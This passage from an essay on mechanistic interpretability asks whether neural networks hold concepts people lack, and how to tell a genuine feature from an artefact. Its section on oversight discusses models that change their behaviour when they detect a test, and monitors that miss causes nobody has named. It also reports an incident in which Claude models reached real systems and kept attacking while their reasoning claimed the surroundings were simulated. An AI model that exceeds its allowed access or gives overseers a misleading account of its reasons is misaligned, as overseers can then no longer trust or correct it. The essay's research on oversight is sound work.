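The conclusion is much weaker than it looks. Computers store each activation with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and in principle we could describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the gap then concerns the length of descriptions. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. There are only about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of these properties has a description that short. But the same is true of ten light switches, so the lack of short descriptions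 doesn't show that a network has concepts we lack.

Almost all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that no network uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this too, and treat the existence of usable but indescribable concepts as a question for experiments. In one sense, no such concepts can exist. A real network can use only distinctions that its weights compute, and the weights are a finite description, so every feature it uses also has a finite description, though perhaps not a helpful one. A network with 7 billion parameters fits into about 14 gigabytes, and a researcher can specify one direction in a layer of 1,000 activations with 1,000 numbers, or about two kilobytes.

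People need a short, usable description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the example of a complete record of a network's calculation, which proves that a given input leads to a given output but is a poor explanation. They suggest that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the network. If it grew with the square root of the number of parameters, for instance, a network with 100 times as many parameters would need an explanation only ten times as long.

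The counting argument's conclusion would hold even if every useful feature had an everyday name, so it implies nothing about the documented cases. The cases do offer evidence about how long a concept's description needs to be. The definition of a knot's slope fits on one line, and slope accounts for all the improvement the network's predictions gained from the geometry. The reasons for good chess moves seem harder to state briefly, since the short programs that Press and Golubev collected usually failed to separate the best move from the alternatives. That failure may instead reflect the limits of the language models that wrote the programs.

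### Tools that look for familiar things

Pierucci and colleagues also make a more persuasive argument about research methods:

1. Many interpretability tools, such as probes, start from a property that a person has chosen.
2. When a tool does not start from one, researchers usually judge its results by whether people can label them.
3. Methods like these would turn up mostly familiar concepts even in a network full of unfamiliar ones.

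The fact that researchers have found mostly familiar concepts is therefore poor evidence that networks mostly use such concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare the scarcity of unfamiliar concepts in these findings to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They explain the scarcity by arguing that hardly anyone has looked in the right way.

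This removes a reason for confidence but gives no evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect language models' concepts to overlap heavily with human ones, because people wrote most of the training text and the models were then trained further on human preferences. That reason does not apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games, or to a protein model.

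If the argument is right, tools that need no labels should find more unfamiliar features than tools that need them. Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, found many in protein models, but biologists already knew what some of them represent, and others are probably by-products.

Even sparse autoencoders have human assumptions built in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction. Users of some popular versions also assume that a weakly active feature is rarely important. Suppose a chess network judged a position by adding up 500 weak signals, none of which mattered much alone. An autoencoder of this kind might discard most of them, losing the concept before anyone had tried to name it.

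### What the successes can establish

The successful translations are also a selected sample, because researchers publish a translation when it works. The physicists who studied dusty plasmas could read unfamiliar relations from the curves their networks had learned, so people can translate at least some of what a model has learned and they have not. But among 1,000 machine-only concepts, there would be 50 successes to report if 5 per cent could be translated and 800 if 80 per cent could. A dozen published successes are compatible with either figure.

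The chess study shows how the selection can happen within a single project. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their candidate vectors because a weaker network did not learn enough from the examples. This was sensible, since most of those vectors were probably worthless. But a real concept that was very hard to teach would have failed the same test, so the grandmasters were never shown one. We therefore can't use their progress to estimate what share of AlphaZero's ideas a person could learn.

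The failures don't show what proportion of machine-only concepts can be translated either. The five strange formulas for gravity came from a network that either had no simple law to translate or had been damaged by fine-tuning, and people already knew the law of gravity. Biologists have done little to study the unlabelled protein features individually. To estimate the proportion, researchers would need a sample that wasn't chosen for being easy to explain, and they would have to try seriously to explain every item in it.

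### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two hopeful claims. The first is that people and sufficiently large networks will end up with the same concepts. The second is that people can learn a machine's concepts from good explanations, even if they would never have formed them alone. The second could be true even if the first is false, but if people and machines already shared all their concepts, there would be nothing left to teach.

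The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued for shared concepts under the name of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The idea is that the world itself favours certain summaries, so that any good learner will find them. Imagine 2,000 flips of a bent coin, divided into two halves, X₁ and X₂. The coin's bias, Λ, has two special properties. Once we know it, the first half tells us nothing more about the second:

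P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

We can also estimate the bias closely from either half alone. Suppose a person and a machine each have a summary with both properties. The machine can work out its summary from either half, so its summary is information the halves share. The person's summary accounts for everything the halves share, so it must contain the machine's. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two summaries contain essentially the same information.

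The argument is hard to extend from coins to real concepts. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work and objected that its theorems did not yet support several of its main claims, and that there had been few experiments. The argument also requires both learners to have summaries with the special properties and to observe the same things. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which represent a smell as the changing response of several gas sensors. A network trained on those responses might group smells in a way that no human does.

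The physics cases support the hypothesis only in part. Cranmer and colleagues' networks learned the forces between particles on their own, as the hypothesis predicts, but only when the researchers limited the messages. In the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks represented mainly the force or mainly the shape of the ellipse, depending on the length of their memory. Both are real regularities, so sharing a world did not determine which one a network would mainly represent.

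The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a similar claim about networks alone. Pierucci and colleagues summarise it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards one shared statistical picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. To test this, researchers compare which items each model treats as similar. But some measures rate larger networks as more alike regardless of what they represent. After Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for size, they found much weaker evidence that whole representations converge, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. For example, two models might both place puffins next to razorbills but disagree about whether birds as a group are closer to fish or to aeroplanes.

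Agreement between networks doesn't imply agreement with people. For example, the standard patterns added to an image to fool one network often fool another, though people barely notice them. The two networks have evidently converged on something, but it isn't a human concept. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. If that is generally true, these adversarial patterns are an exception.

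Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models improve. They argue that superhuman systems will, by definition, do things that people don't know how to do. This doesn't fully support their expectation, because some superhuman systems may simply compute more. According to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, suggested that a model's abstractions may become clearer as it approaches human ability and then more alien as it goes beyond. If so, researchers could see steady progress for years and still be wrong to expect it to continue.

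None of the cases tests Olah's suggestion, because none compares similar models on both sides of the human level. AlphaZero would be a good subject for such a test, since its saved versions range from beginner to superhuman. The 3SUM algorithm is slight evidence against the pessimistic half of the suggestion, because Claude, a very capable model, used familiar ingredients, although the proof does not show how it chose them.

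### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a principle they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". In both forms, people may use notes, computers and as much time as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no argument for it. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, which is a reason to investigate the principle but not evidence for it.

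They compare the principle to a known result about computers. Given enough memory and time, any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other of the same class. But imitating a system is much easier than understanding it. A person with a pencil could carry out the calculations of a 7-billion-parameter network. At one multiplication a second, the person would need about 220 years to produce a single word or part of a word, and still wouldn't know why the network produced it. The conjecture about minds requires short explanations to exist, and the result about computers doesn't show that they do.

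The class of complexity is also undefined. If it contained only the systems that people can understand, the principle would be true but useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for a precise definition, which would at least let someone look for a counterexample.

They do argue for a related claim, that successful networks contain something true about the world. They borrow the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that our best theories predict so accurately that it would be a miracle if they were badly wrong. They suggest that a network that predicts new cases extremely well likewise probably represents real things and real laws. This argument has limits, because a network can predict the planetary orbits by continuing ellipses, which are real but are not the law of gravity. Good prediction is evidence that a network has found some regularity, but it doesn't show that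 the regularity is the deepest one or that people could put it into words.

The strong form of explanatory optimism is the view that every important feature will eventually be explained with enough effort, which no finite list of failures could refute. The weak form is that most will be, but the existing cases can't test this because they were selected for success. The gradual improvement of the 3SUM proof is at least an encouraging example of what effort can do.

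### Overseers who monitor only what they can name

Weak explanatory optimism would be excellent news for someone who wants to learn from a model. A biologist who understands nine of a network's ten important features can use those nine, but an overseer with the same understanding may have missed the one that leads to harm. The successes in science therefore offer limited reassurance about safety, even if they turn out to be typical.

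Overseers currently test models for dangers that people have described, such as deception, seeking power, resisting shutdown or deliberately underperforming. Pierucci and colleagues consider these categories indispensable but doubt that they are complete. A model's choice might depend on something nobody has a word for, such as a particular combination of who is watching, which tools are available and how nearly finished the task is. A monitor that checks only the named categories would report nothing unusual and miss this cause, even though it was correct about every category.

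Some familiar categories may also combine things that are separate inside the model. People use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that three things may vary partly independently: whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour as a result, and whether it has an internal representation of the test that researchers can adjust. An overseer who measures one and assumes the others could be badly misled.

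Even an ordinary question about a model's state can be hard to answer. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which people had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake let the models reach real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Yet making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic concluded that people should not infer what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of an alien concept, but it shows how easily overseers can mistake a readable account for the cause of an action, the danger that Christiano and colleagues identified with the human simulator.

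Future training could also reduce the overlap that overseers depend on. Language models share many concepts with people partly because they learn from human writing. When agents train together and are rewarded only for success, their messages have to be useful to each other but not to people. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had first learned human language drifted away from it when rewarded this way, unless extra constraints kept them close to it. The agents' internal concepts might drift too, even when their messages still look like ordinary English.

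Overseers don't need to understand everything, however. In the vault, they only need an honest answer about whether the camera shows what is really there. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. Many outcomes people care about are familiar, even when the reasoning behind them is strange. Overseers can tolerate many unexplained concepts if they have a reliable way to ask about outcomes. But nobody has yet shown how to train a reporter that is certain to be a direct translator.

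Overseers could also monitor features that have no name, but an alarm that went off whenever any of them was unusually active would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a model has 6,000 unlabelled features, each unusually active in one out of 10,000 ordinary conversations. If the features activate independently, at least one will set off the alarm in about 45 per cent of ordinary conversations. The alarm would be much more useful if it covered only the features that interventions had linked to harmful actions. Overseers could select those features using evidence of what they do, without having to name them.

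## How to tell a new concept from an artefact

An alarm that monitors unnamed features is useful only if those features come from the model, not from the method that found them. The same is true of features we hope to learn from. Six checks help separate a new concept from an artefact. Stability and use concern the model, truth concerns the world, and novelty concerns what people already know. Teachability and statement concern whether people can adopt the concept. A result can be valuable without passing all six. A blood test does not have to be new to biologists, and the feature behind a safety alarm does not have to be teachable.

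### Stability

A structure is stable if it reappears when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point, or look for it with a different method. This rules out accidents of a single run.

Sparse autoencoders often do badly on this check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Of about 32,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30 per cent were. Training more autoencoders gave more features a match, but slowly. With nine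 autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature's counterpart in the second autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

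Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found convincing feature labels even in networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for trained networks. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces similar activations each time it appears, even in a random network, so an autoencoder can give it a feature. The scores did not reflect that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained networks than in the random ones, where each feature stayed tied to one word or a few.

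*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on a randomised network as well as the trained one. Simon and Zou did this for their protein model and found no matches with known labels in the randomised version. This makes the trained model's matches much more credible than a good label score alone would.

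In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, despite explaining 71 per cent of the variation. On real language models, they forced parts of the autoencoder to stay at or near random values. These versions scored almost the same as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of their labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers. But "near random" still allows quite a lot of learning. One version let each direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves 36 per cent of its squared length free to fit the data. The result is therefore better evidence that the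 scores are insensitive than that autoencoders learn nothing.

The most encouraging reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionary was smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were mostly active on surface details such as word fragments.

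Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activations, which each run divides differently. Suppose a feature in one run points equally along three mutually perpendicular features from another run. Its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, although the second dictionary can express it exactly. In such cases the whole region may be the stable thing to study. More generally, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature or a larger structure) as a hypothesis to test.

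More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to its final level by then, so it is a poor guide to whether the features will reappear.

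A feature that appears in only some runs may still be a real but rare concept, since autoencoders tend to miss whatever occurs infrequently. Nor does appearing in every run rule out an artefact, because all the runs share the same data and assumptions. If the photographs usually show puffins on grassy clifftops, a bird network would learn that association every time it was trained on them. Finding the structure with a different kind of method is therefore better evidence than finding it in another run.

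### Use

To check whether a model uses a feature, researchers predict what will happen when they change it, make the change, and compare its effect with the effects of control changes of similar size. This rules out information that the network contains but does not use.

The controls matter because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions that were supposed to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, adding the right direction had an effect of 0.824, while four other directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Alibaba's Qwen, the right direction had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction only 0.175, but three comparison directions built in a similar way to the right one had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. With only the random control,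 the effect in Qwen would have wrongly seemed specific to the task.

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the target. Another common control uses the same examples as the target direction but flips the signs of some of them at random. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that, in a Qwen model, about a quarter of these control directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the target, so they still contained much of the concept they were supposed to lack.

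Using several controls together is safer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried to change seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four language models. Raj compared each intended direction with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions made from mislabelled examples, and directions that disturbed the model's unrelated outputs equally. The intended directions worked substantially better than all three. Raj also chose each intervention on one set of data and tested it unchanged on another, so tuning to the test data could not explain the success. Some interventions still damaged abilities that the selection had not protected, such as those needed for other benchmarks.

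An intervention can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A, B and C, then reassigned the letters. Steering with these directions then favoured the original letter more than the original judgement. If the letters had stayed the same, the results would have looked like evidence that the directions controlled the model's judgement.

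Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They give the example of zebra finches, whose song breaks down at once when researchers temporarily silence one brain region, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other parts of the brain, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Switching off part of a neural network can have the opposite problem. Later components sometimes compensate, so removing a feature may change nothing even if the network normally uses it.

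Schut and colleagues tested their method on AlphaZero using strategic themes that people had already named. When they strengthened a theme's vector inside the network, AlphaZero chose more of the moves that solve puzzles on that theme, and more accurate vectors had a larger effect. This is good evidence for the method, but showing that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered vectors would require running the same test on them.

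### Truth

A feature that passes the first two checks supports a claim about a model. Hu and colleagues argue that such a claim can only suggest hypotheses about the world, because a network can predict its data through calculations very different from the process that produced the data. Testing these hypotheses requires evidence from outside the model, such as new measurements or an experiment.

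The nanobody features show how much has to happen in between. Consider three claims:

1. The network uses a certain feature when it predicts that a nanobody will withstand heat.
2. Nanobodies with the amino acids that this feature marks tend to have higher melting temperatures.
3. Replacing those amino acids lowers the melting temperature.

Intervening inside the network can support the first claim but provides no evidence for the other two. Measuring new nanobodies would test the second claim, but only altering real nanobodies would test the third, which is the one a drug developer cares about. Researchers can run both of these tests without the network, so its mistakes cannot affect the results. A proof provides the same independent check on a mathematical claim.

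New data can mislead if they share a flaw with the old data, such as a delay in processing patients' blood. The new data may also include too few cases. The second Alzheimer's cohort had 25 people, so the fragment-length classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect.

Searching through many features can also turn up links that are due to chance. Someone who tests 10,000 features unrelated to a disease, and accepts any link that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, should expect about 500 false discoveries. The salmon result came from a similar failure to allow for many comparisons. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidates in one set of data and testing them in another, with a procedure fixed in advance.

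### Novelty

To check whether a concept is new, researchers can start by searching the literature, including other fields that may use a different name for it. They should then ask specialists, who know about unpublished work. Such work was at issue in an October 2026 dispute over a system, found by Claude agents, that resembles CRISPR, the basis of a common gene-editing tool.

Language models make the search harder because their training data may include a concept from an obscure paper that nobody on the research team knows. A program that learned only from its own games cannot have taken a concept from people, but people may still have thought of it first.

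Specialists may also have a concept that they have never written down. One way to check is to ask them for predictions before they see the result. If chess coaches who have never heard of a supposedly new concept already choose the moves it recommends, they have the concept. In the first phase of the grandmaster study, four players were tested this way and solved only a quarter of the puzzles. But a player who knows the idea can still fail a puzzle because the calculation is long, so low scores alone do not prove that the idea is new.

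### Teachability

A concept is teachable if people who study it do better on unseen cases than a control group. The control group needs equally good lessons that leave the concept out. Otherwise, the improvement may come from practice or from learning which kinds of answers score well.

The grandmaster study had no control group. A better version would randomly assign some players to study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and others to study equally surprising solutions from unrelated positions. Everyone would then try the same new puzzles. Suppose the control group stays at 25 per cent, the original players' score before the lesson, and the taught group reaches 46 per cent, their score afterwards in the preprint. *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning medical studies, gives a formula for the number of observations needed in each group:

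n = [z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For the usual 5 per cent threshold of significance, z₁ is 1.960. For 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.842. Power is the probability that the study will detect a difference of this size if it really exists. With rates of 0.25 and 0.46, the average is 0.355 and the formula becomes

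n = (1.960 × 0.677 + 0.842 × 0.660)² / 0.21² = 1.882² / 0.0441 ≈ 80.3

Each group therefore needs about 80 puzzles, or 81 after rounding up. The original study had about 50 test puzzles in total.

This calculation treats every answer as independent, but 12 answers from one player are not. A strong player tends to get many right and a tired one many wrong, so each further answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from someone new. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a cluster is identical and measuring more than one of them gains nothing. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of observations by a design effect, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as

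1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of puzzles per player. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, measures how alike one player's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different players and 1 if they are all the same. With 12 puzzles per player, the numbers grow quickly:

| ICC | Puzzles per group | Players per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 11 |
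| 0.1 | 169 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 258 | 22 |

Four players are too few to estimate the ICC for puzzles like these. Adjusting for ability with the players' pre-lesson scores would somewhat reduce the number of players needed. But puzzles on the same concept also resemble one another, so a study of only one or two concepts would reveal little about the others, however many players took part.

The assumption that the control group stays at 25 per cent matters even more. If studying AlphaZero's unrelated solutions raised the control group's score to 35 per cent, the gap would shrink to 11 points and each group would need 312 puzzles, even if the answers were independent. Some such improvement is quite likely, since it is the main alternative explanation for the grandmasters' gains. A study planned around 80 puzzles could easily miss a real effect of the concept.

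Three of the four grandmasters were rated between 2700 and 2800, and only a few dozen people in the world play that well. A large enough study would have to use weaker players, who may not be ready for the concepts. *Because we have LLMs* points out that controlled comparisons are very difficult when people learn through conversation and can ask questions, because their responses become part of the method. Fixed sets of puzzles avoid this problem but may teach less well, so if nobody improves, the teaching could be the reason.

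### Statement

The final check is whether a short definition lets other people apply the concept without seeing the model. The slope of a knot passes because anyone with the two measurements can calculate it. For a feature in a network, researchers could give one group a definition and another group examples, then ask both to sort new cases. If the definition works as well as the examples, it captures what people learn from the examples. If only the examples work, people can learn the concept, but nobody has yet put it into words.

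This check rules out labels that sound right but cannot guide anyone's judgement. But a label may correctly predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about its effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines this distinction. Suppose a feature is active in legal documents, but strengthening it just makes the model's sentences longer. The label "legal language" would describe where the feature is usually active but would be a bad guide to what it does. A good definition should predict both when a feature is active and what effect it has.

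The test also needs human readers, because a description that works for a natural language autoencoder may depend on private meanings.

### Locating a feature without understanding it

Some features may pass the checks on stability and use even though every attempt to define them fails. Pierucci and colleagues describe this situation by distinguishing designation from interpretation. Designating a feature means specifying which one is under study, for example by its number in a dictionary, its direction in the activations or the procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means explaining, in human concepts, what distinction it makes. The label "feature 4,017 in layer 12" designates a feature, so two laboratories could experiment on the same one without knowing what it represents.

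They propose three signs that a feature may have no human counterpart:

1. Researchers can find it reliably across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to explain it produce weak or inconsistent answers, while the feature itself stays the same.

The effect does not have to be meaningful to people. In one of their examples, strengthening a feature makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Researchers could measure that precisely without knowing why it happens. But there are so many possible effects of this kind that some will appear to be real by chance, which is another reason to test them on fresh data.

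The third sign is much weaker than the other two. An unlabelled feature could be noise, although noise should fail the first two tests. It could also be a mixture of, for example, legal citations, French text and the ends of lines. Such a feature may behave consistently and have measurable effects, yet no single label will fit it. Rewriting it in terms of features from other autoencoders might separate the parts. The label may also be poor because the labeller lacked the right knowledge, as someone relying on Swiss-Prot would when labelling the hexapeptide beta helix.

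Even with a fairly good labelling method, most of the unlabelled features would be ordinary. Suppose that 10 features out of 1,000 have no human counterpart, and that the method fails to label all of those and 20 per cent of the others. It would leave 208 features unlabelled, of which 198 would be ordinary and fewer than 5 per cent would have no human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues accept that even a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

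Trying to teach people an unlabelled feature would be more informative than asking for another label. Researchers could show participants examples in which the feature is strong and others in which it is weak, then test whether they sort new examples better than a control group trained on randomly labelled ones. If they do, the feature is not an alien concept, even if nobody can define it. If they don't, it is worth trying again with better examples and specialists, because one failure to teach a feature is hardly stronger evidence than one failure to label it.
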